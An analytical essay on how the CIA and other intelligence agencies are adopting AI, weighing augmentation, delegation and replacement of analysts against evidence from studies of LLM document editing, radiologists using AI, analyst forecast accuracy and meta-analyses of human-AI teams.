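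On 9 April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at an SCSP event that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* gives the fullest account of his speech. Ellis also said the CIA had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year. These included data processing and translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.

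News outlets disagree about how much the AI did alone. Defense One and Government Executive (2026), which carried nearly the same story, say that the CIA used AI to generate the report, but not that it did so without people. The Decoder, citing Politico, calls it "fully autonomous", and OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* uses the word "autonomous". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that no humans were involved. Even an autonomous system may answer a question a person chose, from sources a person selected, and a manager may read the result before it goes out.

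The report's subject and quality are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the AI assessed a foreign government's intentions or summarised cables, or whether an analyst would have done it better. The announcement shows that the CIA was willing to make such a report and say so, but it isn't evidence that the report was good.

Ellis's plans for the next few years look more like augmentation. The CIA will put AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. They will sort material, flag trends for analysts to examine, edit for clarity and compare drafts with the tradecraft standards. "It won't do the thinking for our analysts," Ellis said, but he added that it would help draft key judgements. These are the main conclusions of an assessment, and busy officials may read nothing else. Drafting them is a clerical task only if the analyst has already reached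 those conclusions; otherwise, the AI is doing part of the analysis.

Ellis expects the CIA to treat AI as an "autonomous mission partner" within a decade, with officers managing teams of AI agents to do intelligence work faster and on a larger scale. An officer in charge of 20 agents can't follow every step. The officer would assign the work, deal with problems and approve results. Under many arrangements, the agents would be replacing analysts, with the officer reviewing their work.

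Ellis also said that the agency was in a hurry because AI was vital to keeping an intelligence lead over China. The CIA had doubled its reporting on foreign technology, he said, and had raised its Center for Cyber Intelligence to a full mission centre. He warned that the CIA "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI, and said that it would spread its work over several suppliers. Ellis didn't name a company, but Defense One connects his warning with a dispute earlier in 2026, in which the AI company Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons and the president ordered agencies to stop using its tools. The episode suggests that an agency that has dismissed its analysts can lose its capacity to write reports through a contract dispute, a risk that accuracy figures don't measure.

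Ratcliffe defended the pace that summer, saying, "We simply can't afford to wait for a risk-free approach to emerging tech" (quoted in DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). He is right that no approach is free of risk, including relying on analysts. But an agency can correct its course only if it finds out when its products are wrong, and it will never find out for many of its judgements.

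### Proposals in the CIA's own journal

*Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025) proposes replacing the intelligence cycle with a network of teams of people and AI systems that collect, analyse and distribute information at the same time. Three current and former CIA officials wrote the paper, which appeared in the agency's journal, *Studies in Intelligence*.

Grunspan and colleagues would keep intelligence officers but turn them into supervisors in three phases. In the first, AI takes over repetitive tasks, and officers move from processing data to overseeing the systems and verifying their output. In the second, officers work with AI that combines many kinds of data, while they guide the hypotheses and plan for different scenarios. In the third, AI monitors world events and develops strategies, and people concentrate on oversight, ethics, leadership and final decisions.

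The plan is less clear about how much people would supervise. In the third phase, they make the final decisions, but AI also "autonomously detects and exploits opportunities" to influence adversaries. On the ten-step scale that Parasuraman and colleagues used, a system that waits for approval is at the fifth step, and one that acts first and reports afterwards is at the seventh. The plan seems to combine the two. It also extends the machine's role from telling officials about the world to changing it, so the machine could act on a mistaken judgement before anyone had read it.

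In the second phase, AI would "synthesize new data to fill gaps", which should also worry anyone who writes under the American tradecraft standards. Those standards require analysts to separate information from assumption, and a gap in the evidence is often the most important thing for a reader to know about. Synthetic data may be useful for training or simulation, but in an assessment it could hide the reason for low confidence. Grunspan and colleagues acknowledge that their vision depends on large advances in AI, and they do not test it.

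The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence has also published a broader proposal by a former senior analyst. In *Software-Defined Intelligence*, Schlickenmaier argues that generative AI has increased the pressure on agencies to radically change how they meet their customers' demands. He divides "software-defined intelligence" into six forms, proposes investments and policy changes to support them, and warns that the agencies could become obsolete before they notice. His introduction presents this as a new way to think about the whole craft of intelligence, not just analysis. It doesn't call for removing analysts or limiting them to supervision.

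The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* cites Schlickenmaier among those who have argued for updating the intelligence cycle, but proposes dropping the cycle instead. It argues that using AI to speed up each stage preserves a structure designed for a time when information was scarce and experts were few. It would replace the cycle with continuous, quantified judgements that machines help to maintain. That would suit a forecast such as the chance of another sarin attack, which an agency could update with every new report. But it would also produce many more updates than any analyst could examine, so although the proposal keeps analysts, they may have little to do.

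### Errors that build up in unattended work

Teams of agents and continuous judgements both require machines to work for long periods on material that other machines have already changed, so a small early mistake can spread through everything that follows. Three Microsoft researchers, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), measured something close to this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. They gave 19 language models real documents from 52 professional fields and asked for a series of edits that could be undone.

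In one case, the model had to split a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense and then, in a fresh session, merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would return the original. The researchers ran ten of these round trips in a row, making 20 edits, and wrote software for each field to score how closely the result matched the original. The score depends on meaning, so changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower it, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it a lot.

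| Model | Score after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96% |

The three best models lost 25 per cent on average, and the average for all 19 was about half. Losses were greater with longer documents and when irrelevant files were mixed in with the relevant ones, as they will be in any analyst's folder. Giving the models tools for editing files and running code didn't help, although the researchers used only a basic set-up. The models did best with computer code. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model, reached the researchers' standard for readiness, a score of 98 after 20 edits, in 11 of the 52 fields.

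The pattern of errors matters more for intelligence than the average. Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly altered it. An editor may notice a missing paragraph, but a changed date or quantity looks like any other. About 80 per cent of the damage came from a few steps at which a document lost ten points or more. The work in between was nearly perfect, so a manager who spot-checked one or two steps could easily see only good ones.

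An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief uses these results to argue against replacing analysts with AI, and compares the process to making photocopies of photocopies. Its author's firm sells AI-based tools that keep a person involved at every step, so the author has an interest in the conclusion. The comparison is fair for a system that keeps rewriting its own drafts, but it fits NGA's machine-generated products less well if the software analyses an image once, marks what it finds and sends the result. Such a system can be wrong, but it has few steps in which errors could build up.

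The study also measured editing, not judgement, and gives no comparable score for people, who make copying errors too. Its figures are already old, since the newest model tested dates from March 2026. The loss fell from about 85 per cent with the November 2024 version of GPT-4o to 28 per cent with GPT 5.4, 16 months later. Companies have released stronger models since. Their scores on this test are hard to find, but an agency buying a system now should expect fewer errors than the table shows.

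Better design could also help. An agency can lock its raw reports so that no model can alter them, and have the system write each new draft from the originals instead of revising the last one. Software can compare every name, date and number in a draft with its source. These measures would catch a changed quantity in a report about protective suits at a Syrian air base, but not a wrong conclusion drawn from the correct quantity.

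## The case for dividing the work between analyst and machine

Software can be good at one part of an analyst's job, such as checking every date in a draft, and bad at another, such as checking the draft's conclusion. Supporters of delegation would therefore give each case, or each part of a case, to either the analyst or the software, depending on which handles it better.

The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published *AI and Expertise*, an article by a counterintelligence analyst under the pen name Martin. It starts from the idea that intelligence is already a form of delegation. The article argues that decision-makers delegate their senses and "sense-making" to an intelligence service because a policymaker can't sit in on another government's deliberations and a military planner can't go and see an enemy's missiles.

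On this view, an analyst who hands material to a machine extends a chain of delegation that began with the president or a minister. That makes the step seem less strange, but it doesn't determine how much to hand over. The decision-makers Martin describes delegate because they lack the capacity to do the work themselves. When an analyst has that capacity, an agency needs to know whether the analyst or the machine would do the work better.

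### Sorting intercepts at the NSA

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, was already matching incoming reports against lists of words in 1960. It now has software that identifies speakers and translates more than 90 languages, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The software narrows millions of intercepts to the relevant fraction.

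Such a system might take a phone call in Arabic, recognise the language, compare the voices with those of known speakers, make a rough translation and score the call for relevance. If the score is high, a linguist listens and decides what the speakers meant. If it is low, the call stays in storage and nobody hears it. This filtering delegates to the machine, under a set rule, the decision about which calls don't matter.

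Language triage is well suited to being divided between software and linguists because one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Passing on an irrelevant call wastes a few minutes of a linguist's time, but dropping the wrong call could mean missing a warning, so the agency can set a low threshold for passing calls on and accept many false alarms. The software can also detect a rare dialect or a bad line before anyone listens. Machine translation is probably worse on such calls, so the agency can lower the threshold further for them. Public figures on how many important calls the software drops are hard to find.

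### A rule for each item

Writers on military work often divide it between people and AI by type of task. Canter's *Automating the Action Officer* (2026), on Pentagon staff officers, considers where to automate rather than whether to, and separates predictable work from ambiguous work. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare Part 2* would give AI the functions that depend on speed, under human direction, and leave judgement and responsibility to people. These divisions are reasonable starting points, but they don't consider whether people or AI make fewer mistakes at each task, and analysts may also do badly on ambiguous reports.

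The delegation rule compares expected losses instead. The expected loss on an item is the chance of each kind of error multiplied by the harm that error would do. Let x stand for everything visible about the item before anyone works on it, such as its language, its source and the machine's confidence. The rule sends the item to the machine when

L_machine(x) < L_analyst(x) + c

where L is the expected loss and c is the cost of the analyst's time, in the same units. Otherwise the item goes to the analyst. The rule ignores the machine's running cost, which is usually small by comparison.

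In an invented example, an agency receives 1,000 items, of which 800 are routine and 200 unusual. The analyst gets 10 per cent of each kind wrong. The machine gets 3 per cent of the routine items wrong but 28 per cent of the unusual ones.

| Arrangement | Errors on routine items | Errors on unusual items | Total errors | Harm, if an unusual error counts ten times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst alone | 80 | 20 | 100 | 280 |
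| Machine alone | 24 | 56 | 80 | 584 |
| Perfect split | 24 | 20 | 44 | 224 |
| Split that mistakes 50 unusual items for routine | 24 | 29 | 53 | 314 |

If every routine item goes to the machine and every unusual one to the analyst, they make 44 errors between them, just over half as many as the machine makes alone, and the analyst reads 200 items instead of 1,000. A manager who compared only the error totals for the analyst alone and the machine alone would miss this gain and replace the analyst. If 50 unusual items go to the machine by mistake, it gets 14 of them wrong instead of the analyst's five, and the total rises to 53.

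The whole gain comes from choosing which items go to the analyst. If the agency gave the analyst 200 items at random, the analyst and the machine would together make 84 errors, slightly more than the machine would make alone.

The last column is less favourable to delegation. If an error on an unusual item does ten times as much harm as one on a routine item, the imperfect split does more harm than an analyst working alone. This is true whenever more than 31 of the 200 unusual items are mistakenly sent to the machine. An agency choosing between these designs therefore has to decide how much harm each kind of error does, as error counts alone are not enough. That is a question for the officials who will act on the intelligence as much as for the engineers.

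If each item takes an analyst ten minutes, then under the rule, unusual items go to the analyst only when an error on one would be worse than losing about 56 minutes of analyst time. That is easily true of a missed warning but may not be true of a miscounted lorry.

### Learning to defer

Dividing the work requires a way to sort routine items from unusual ones. The simplest method is for the machine to answer when its confidence is high and pass the rest to a linguist. But the linguist may not be able to make out the words of a garbled recording either, in which case passing it on wastes time. The machine may also be highly confident in a wrong reading of a joke that any native speaker would have understood.

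Researchers working on "learning to defer" try to deal with this by taking account of people's strengths as well as the machine's. Developers typically collect past items with the right answer, the machine's answer and a person's answer, then train the system to pass on the items that the person is more likely to get right. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, trace the approach to Madras and colleagues, who built on methods that let a system decline to answer. Later researchers studied systems trained specifically to complement people.

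Campagner and colleagues report that De Toni and colleagues showed that finding the best division of work is computationally infeasible in general, so developers have to use approximations. Peng and colleagues showed that a rule for combining a person's answers with a machine's generally can't beat both if it considers only how accurate each is overall. The random split in the invented example fails for much the same reason, because it takes no account of which items the machine gets right, only that it is right 92 per cent of the time.

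Learning to defer, in which a model is trained to hand some cases to an analyst, requires examples with known right answers. An intelligence agency can collect these for translated calls or aircraft counts, but can hardly do so for chemical attacks. The method is therefore easiest to apply to the tasks that agencies are already most willing to automate.

### Why an adversary will try to look ordinary

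In the invented example, the 50 unusual items reached the machine by accident, but a foreign service would choose which ones to disguise. Syrian officers planning another sarin attack, for example, might need to send a message about moving chemicals to an air base. If the message looked unusual, it would go to the analyst, who has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging it. If they worded it like an order for aircraft fuel, it would go to the machine, which has a 28 per cent chance of misjudging it.

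The true figure is probably higher than 28 per cent, because that is the machine's error rate on unusual items in general, and a message written to fool it should cause errors more often. The officers will also write this way only for the messages that matter most to them. The agency could therefore miss the one message it most needed while its average error rate barely changed.

A foreign service can also do the opposite and overload analysts by making ordinary traffic look strange. If it adds 1,000 false alarms to the 200 unusual items, an analyst who had ten minutes for each item now has less than two.

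An agency can keep its sorting rule secret and change it often. It can also send some routine-looking items to analysts at random, but if it sends 5 per cent, a disguised message still has a 95 per cent chance of not reaching an analyst. Random checks are better for measuring errors than for catching a careful adversary. Sorting on features that are hard to fake would help more. The Syrian officers can choose their words freely, but they can't easily hide that the lorry set out from a chemical depot.

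### Radiologists with and without the machine

Delegating each item to either the machine or the analyst wastes information, because it leaves out either the analyst's knowledge of the general who sent the item or the machine's reading of it. It seems better to show the analyst the machine's answer and let the analyst use it together with their own knowledge.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested that idea on 227 professional radiologists and also measured the AI alone. The radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients at Stanford. For each possible finding, they gave a probability and said whether they would treat it or follow it up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, the AI's probabilities, both or neither. The AI, called CheXpert, was trained on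 about 224,000 X-rays and used only the image.

Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists at another hospital to read every case. A finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50 per cent. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with a panel, which is about the best measure an intelligence agency could get on many questions.

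The researchers had 33 of the radiologists read the same 60 cases four times, once under each condition, to see how the AI changed each radiologist's view of a given patient. The readings were at least two weeks apart so that the radiologists would forget the cases. Another 35 read 50 cases without the AI and then again with it.

On its own, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. The best combination of its output and the radiologists' unaided estimates was more accurate than 86 per cent of them, so each had something to add to the other. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it cut the gap between their estimates and the AI's by about 18 per cent. They also took 4 per cent longer when they saw its output. Seeing the patient's history, however, brought their estimates 4 per cent closer to the panel's verdict.

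The AI's answers made the radiologists more accurate when it gave a very low probability that a finding was present, and less accurate when it gave a middling probability. These effects cancelled out, so average accuracy stayed flat.

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a formula for how people revise a probability, written in log-odds (the logarithm of the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false):

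log-odds with AI = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds without AI)

Someone who combined their own reading with the AI's evidence perfectly would have b = 1 and d = 1, and would count only what the AI added to that reading. The version that best fitted the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so they gave the AI much too little weight. That mistake alone would have limited the benefit without doing any harm, because adjusting a judgement too little in the right direction still brings it nearer the truth.

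The damage came from double counting, as the radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own although both were based on the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow has already made a radiologist suspicious, and the same shadow leads the AI to give a probability of 40 per cent. The radiologist takes this as a new reason for suspicion. When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 per cent, the radiologists on average raised their estimates, although correct reasoning would have lowered them.

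If an analyst and a language model both work from the same cable, their conclusions can match without either adding anything beyond what the cable contains. Intelligence analysts will recognise this problem from reports that repeat one another.

The researchers then used the AI's probability to work out whether each case should have gone to the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with the AI. They put the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10 and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. Even when a missed finding costs far more, radiologists should take part in only 51 per cent of cases, and in most of those they should not see the AI's answer. The most accurate division made fewer costly errors than having radiologists read everything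 unaided, and saved $4.90 a case. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

This is good evidence that showing experts the answer of a more accurate machine can fail to help them, and that the reason can be a specific mistake in reasoning. The evidence that a divided system would work is weaker, because the researchers calculated that system's results from readings made under other arrangements. Radiologists who knew that the AI had kept the easy cases might read the remaining ones differently. Few experiments in any field have tested a fixed division of labour.

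The finding also depends on the radiologists' failure to combine the information properly, which training might correct. If they had combined it properly, many more cases would have gone to a radiologist using the AI. About 48 per cent of the radiologists did improve with it.

CheXpert also gave a number without a reason. A language model can name the report it relied on, which at least gives analysts a chance to notice that they have already read it. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their conclusion applies to generative AI. A current model could also read the patient's history, which CheXpert was not given. Radiologists would then have less to add, and more cases would probably go to the machine alone.

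### Who checks what the machine kept

If software wrongly discards a phone call, no linguist translates it and the error goes undetected. Agarwal and colleagues faced a similar problem in medicine, where they couldn't simply use later medical records as their standard, partly because doctors order follow-up tests according to what the radiologist thought was there. An agency that judged its sorting only by the items that reached its analysts would overestimate how well the sorting worked.

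Somebody therefore has to check the items the machine kept, which is hard because the analyst checking them may make more mistakes than the machine. In the invented example, the analyst is wrong about 10 per cent of routine items and the machine about 3 per cent. Suppose the items are yes-or-no questions, the errors are unrelated and the analyst audits 100 routine items. The two will disagree on about 12, and the machine will be right on nearly ten of those. An agency that counted every disagreement as a machine error would estimate the machine's error rate at about four times its true level.

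The audit needs a better judge than one ordinary analyst. A panel like the five chest specialists would work, but it costs at least five times as much per item, so the samples will be small. The auditors shouldn't work for the office that bought the system, and they should write down their answers before they see the machine's, because automation bias could otherwise lead them to approve its errors.

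Better records would make a reviewer's job easier. The Cipher Brief article that proposes dropping the intelligence cycle points out that finished documents rarely include the hypotheses an analyst considered or the source biases the analyst weighed. It recommends replacing the document with a searchable log of every step. In ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*, Suitor, a former targeting analyst who now works for an AI company, describes a related gap: an analyst who pastes part of a report into an AI system knows what was left out, but the person reviewing the result does not. Suitor wants a record of what the AI proposed, and what the analyst accepted or rejected, to be kept with the work. His company has an interest in selling such systems, but the gap he describes is real. However, a log will not get anyone to read the calls that the software left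 out.

Audits also help an agency see when to move the dividing line. The rule depends on two error rates, and companies now release new models every few months. If a new model cut the machine's error rate on unusual items from 28 per cent to 9, the rule would send it everything. Delegation is thus an unstable halfway point between augmentation and replacement. Before adopting the rule, an agency should understand that it is agreeing to replace its analysts on any task where the machine comes to make fewer errors than they do.

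### When the meaning lies in the combination

The rule judges each item separately and adds up the losses, which assumes that the meaning of one item never depends on another. Agarwal and colleagues simplified in the same way by considering one medical condition at a time. In intelligence work, this assumption is often false. An order for protective suits at a Syrian air base may be routine, and so may cancelled leave at an army chemical unit. A machine could file both correctly by any test that looks at single items, and nobody would notice that they came in the same week.

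In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, worries about losses of this kind. Edmondson argues that platforms which reward speed and legibility can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that the pressure rarely shows up as immediate error. Under delegation, every error rate a manager tracks could improve while the agency's understanding of Syria got worse. No publicly known experiment has measured such an effect in an intelligence agency, and one would be difficult to design.

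The objection to machines is weaker than it first appears, because no analyst ever saw all the reports either. Agencies divide their work by region and by type of source, and secrecy rules keep many reports apart. Software that reads everything is more able than any person to notice two routine items that arrived together, provided that somebody has set it to look. An agency could use one system to sort the items and another to search all of them, including those the first one dropped, for odd combinations to give to an analyst.

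The analyst would then have to decide whether a combination was a warning or a coincidence. The answer depends on how often air bases order suits in the same week that a chemical unit cancels leave, and an analyst who never reads routine traffic will have little sense of how often this happens. The software can supply a count, but only of what it recognised. It would be worth having analysts read a random sample of routine items from their own region every week, even though the machine makes fewer mistakes on those items than they do.

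## Do analysts with AI make fewer errors than analysts or AI alone?

To choose between augmentation, replacement and delegation, an agency needs three error rates on the same questions: those of its analysts without AI, the AI alone, and its analysts with AI. Public studies that measure all three on intelligence work are hard to find. The performance of one office's analysts without AI is well documented, and in a small experiment soldiers worked on the Khan Shaykhun case with and without AI. The best evidence on AI alone comes from forecasting contests, while the best evidence on people working with AI comes from experiments in fields such as medicine, education and programming.

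### How often analysts are right

Intelligence agencies seldom measure how accurate their forecasts are. Between March 2005 and December 2011, analysts in the Middle East and Africa Division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes for senior officials, made this possible by giving numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts in the internal versions of their reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 of these forecasts, made by 15 analysts, after two experts from outside the division had determined what happened.

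In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts gave a probability above 50 per cent to an event that happened or below 50 per cent to one that didn't. Mandel and Barnes also calculated a Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An analyst who gives an event a 75 per cent chance scores (0.75 − 1)², or about 0.06, if it happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The Canadian analysts averaged 0.074.

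The analysts' main fault was underconfidence, some of which could be corrected with arithmetic alone. The correction that best fitted their record moved forecasts of 75 per cent to 90, and forecasts of 25 per cent to 10. In the American vocabulary, they were writing "likely" where they could have written "very likely". They were most underconfident on hard questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers, perhaps because they had to defend their answers to sceptical managers and officials. The correction cut the average gap between the stated probabilities and the actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6. It would probably do less well on new forecasts, since Mandel and Barnes fitted it to the same forecasts they tested it on.

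The impressive 94 per cent depends on how hard the questions were. One published example gives a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries will decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months, and most countries make no such decision in most six-month periods. About a fifth of the numbered forecasts were too vague for a clear verdict, but including them with partial marks raised the Brier score only to 0.090. Managers and colleagues had also reviewed the forecasts, so the 94 per cent measures the performance of an office and its procedures more than that of an analyst working alone.

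Of the 3,881 judgements in the reports, 60 per cent were plain forecasts, 15 per cent were conditional ("if X happens, then Y is likely"), and 25 per cent explained something that had already happened or was under way. An answer to "Who released the gas?" would belong in the last group. Mandel and Barnes didn't score the conditional or explanatory judgements, so even this unusually good record leaves out two-fifths of the analysts' judgements.

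### Soldiers with and without an AI tool

Nitzl and colleagues tested whether AI helps by recruiting 30 soldiers from a master's course in intelligence and security studies, one of whom they excluded for technical reasons. They randomly assigned 14 to use the AI functions of deepCOM and 15 to work without them. Both groups had the same browser interface and 50 articles. The soldiers without AI had a keyword search instead of one that answered questions, the opening words of each paragraph instead of a summary, and no automatic labels.

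Each soldier had 25 minutes to answer factual questions, citing at least one source for each, and then five minutes to rate how likely each statement in a list was and how confident they were. Seven experienced military analysts answered the same questions without AI or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average. The researchers gave the soldiers points for matching these experts.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | χ² | p |
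|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, total points | 18.2 | 11.5 | 7.29 | 0.007 |
| Task 1 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 9.26 | 0.002 |
| Task 2 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0.82 | 0.365 |
| Task 3 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 16.08 | <0.001 |
| Task 4 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 3.50 | 0.061 |
| Task 5 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.51 | 0.219 |
| Task 6, first part | 3.2 | 1.4 | 3.74 | 0.053 |
| Task 6, second part | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.378 |
| Distance from experts' probabilities (lower is better) | 0.85 | 1.04 | 3.92 | 0.047 |
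| Distance from experts' confidence (lower is better) | 1.09 | 1.04 | 0.22 | 0.639 |

The p column gives the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the AI made no difference. The soldiers with AI did clearly better overall on the factual questions, and they were ahead on all but one of the 21 items. Their advantage was largest on questions that could be answered in a few words, as in Tasks 1 and 3. The gap could easily be due to chance on questions that called for a longer argument, as in Tasks 2 and 5.

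A higher score here doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. Both groups did worse on the later questions because they were running out of time, and a question left blank scored no higher than a wrong answer. The AI may mainly have helped the soldiers answer more questions. That would still be useful to an agency in a hurry, but it is weak evidence that AI would reduce mistakes by an analyst with a whole day.

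The probability ratings are closer to analytic judgements, but the evidence from them is weaker. The overall difference between the groups is only just statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level. The AI group's ratings were clearly closer to the experts' on two of the six tasks, Task 1 (0.66 against 1.05) and Task 4 (0.64 against 1.11), and the other four showed no reliable difference. One of the statements they rated was that the gas was something other than sarin, chlorine or a mixture of the two. Almost all the experts rated this "highly unlikely", as did most of the AI group, while the soldiers without AI on average rated it only "unlikely".

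Using AI didn't bring the soldiers' confidence any closer to the experts'. On a three-step scale, the soldiers averaged 2.02 and the unhurried experts 2.38. Nitzl and colleagues had expected better answers to come with more confidence, and suspect that time pressure made all the soldiers unsure. But confidence is supposed to depend partly on the quality of the sources, and the soldiers with and without AI had the same 50 articles, so a large difference in confidence between them would have been a little worrying.

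The tool did worse when evidence was contradictory or missing. One trick question asked which other nations took part in the American air strike, and the answer was none. The other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and the experts' answer was also that there were none. deepCOM's search got both wrong because it always found some passage that could pass for an answer. Analysts often have to report that there is no sign of something, and a search tool that can't return that result will push them towards finding one. The study dates from 2024, and current systems may handle such questions better.

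Other features of the experiment limit what an agency can learn from it. All the soldiers were students, and there was only one scenario. Nitzl and colleagues assume that experienced analysts would see even more value in the tools, but it seems at least as plausible that they would see less, since they already know where to look. Accuracy meant agreement with seven experts, so a soldier who saw something the experts had missed could not score above them. One of the four authors works for Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, although the paper declares no conflict of interest.

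The researchers didn't test deepCOM alone, although they could have given it all 21 questions and marked its answers as they marked the soldiers'. The published results are compatible with deepCOM scoring 10 points alone, which would mean the soldiers added a great deal, or 25, which would mean they lowered the score.

### A gain over the person, a loss against the better of the two

Experiments score people in different units, so researchers who want to combine them usually convert each result to a common scale. One such scale is Hedges' g:

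g = J × (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ s

Here s is the standard deviation within the groups, a measure of how much individuals differ, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. In the German experiment, the gap in factual scores was 6.7 points and s was about 6.3. With J at 0.97, g is about 1.04, which is a large effect. But with so few soldiers, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 1.8.

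*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would beat about 70 per cent of people working unaided. Most experiments measure this gain over the human alone.

Only 171 of the results came from experiments that also tested the AI by itself, which let the researchers compare the combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination did worse on average (g = −0.35), so an agency that knew which of the two was better would, on average, have done better to use only that one.

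The same three researchers had found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), mostly with older kinds of AI. The two analyses share almost no studies.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | mostly not generative | generative only |
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 (171 with AI tested alone) |
| Person with AI, against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
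| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The ranges in brackets are 95 per cent confidence intervals. They overlap in both rows, so the table does not show that people have become worse at working with AI.

The second comparison is slightly biased against the combination, because researchers pick the better of the person and the AI after seeing the results, and in a small experiment some of the winner's lead is luck. If the person, the AI and the pair were all equally good, the person or the AI would usually still outscore the pair by chance. But luck can't fully explain the pair's shortfall, because luck would produce one whether the person or the AI was stronger. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was stronger (g = 0.46).

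In an experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, people working with AI were less accurate than the AI alone on one task and more accurate than either alone on another. The researchers used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 69 per cent. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and people with the AI 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, while people who are bad at it can't tell and so reject correct answers. Meehl and his colleagues found much the same in clinicians who overruled a formula, and the radiologists who gained nothing on average from a more accurate system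 also fit the pattern.

This weakens the case for augmentation as a long-term plan, because AI improves an expert's accuracy most reliably when the expert is more accurate than the AI. As models improve, they will overtake experts on more tasks, moving those tasks from the bird group to the hotel group. Analysts will still do better on them with AI than without it, so a manager who compares only those two options will see augmentation succeed and miss that the AI alone would have done even better.

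The type of task also mattered. In the 2024 analysis, the average effect of combining people with AI was negative when people had to choose between set options (g = −0.27). It was positive when they had to create something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), though the true effect could be zero. Deciding which government's account of Khan Shaykhun to believe is a choice between options, while drafting the report is creation. Analysts might therefore benefit more from working with AI on drafting than on judgement, although drafting a key judgement involves both.

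Both analyses provide weak evidence in favour of dividing the work between people and AI. Only three of the 106 experiments in the 2024 analysis had assigned them separate subtasks in advance, and the average gain over the better of the person or AI alone (0.22) could have been due to chance. By 2026 there were more such experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the work was associated with larger gains over the person alone (p = 0.005) and better results relative to the better of the two (p = 0.031). Gains over the person alone were also larger when the AI explained its answers, although explanations had made no detectable difference in the 2024 analysis. The researchers call these findings exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

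### How far to trust the averages

The figure g = 0.53 combines accuracy with quality and speed, so an agency can't conclude from it alone that people make fewer mistakes with AI. An experiment in which people finished sooner with AI but made just as many errors would count as a gain.

The results also vary between experiments, and about 93 per cent of that variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor prediction for any one office. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over the person alone, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished, although a standard method for estimating missing studies found none. Removing the outlying experiments left the gain at 0.45 and shrank the loss against the better of the person or the AI alone from 0.35 to 0.20. The direction of both results therefore seems solid, but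 the size of the loss seems less certain.

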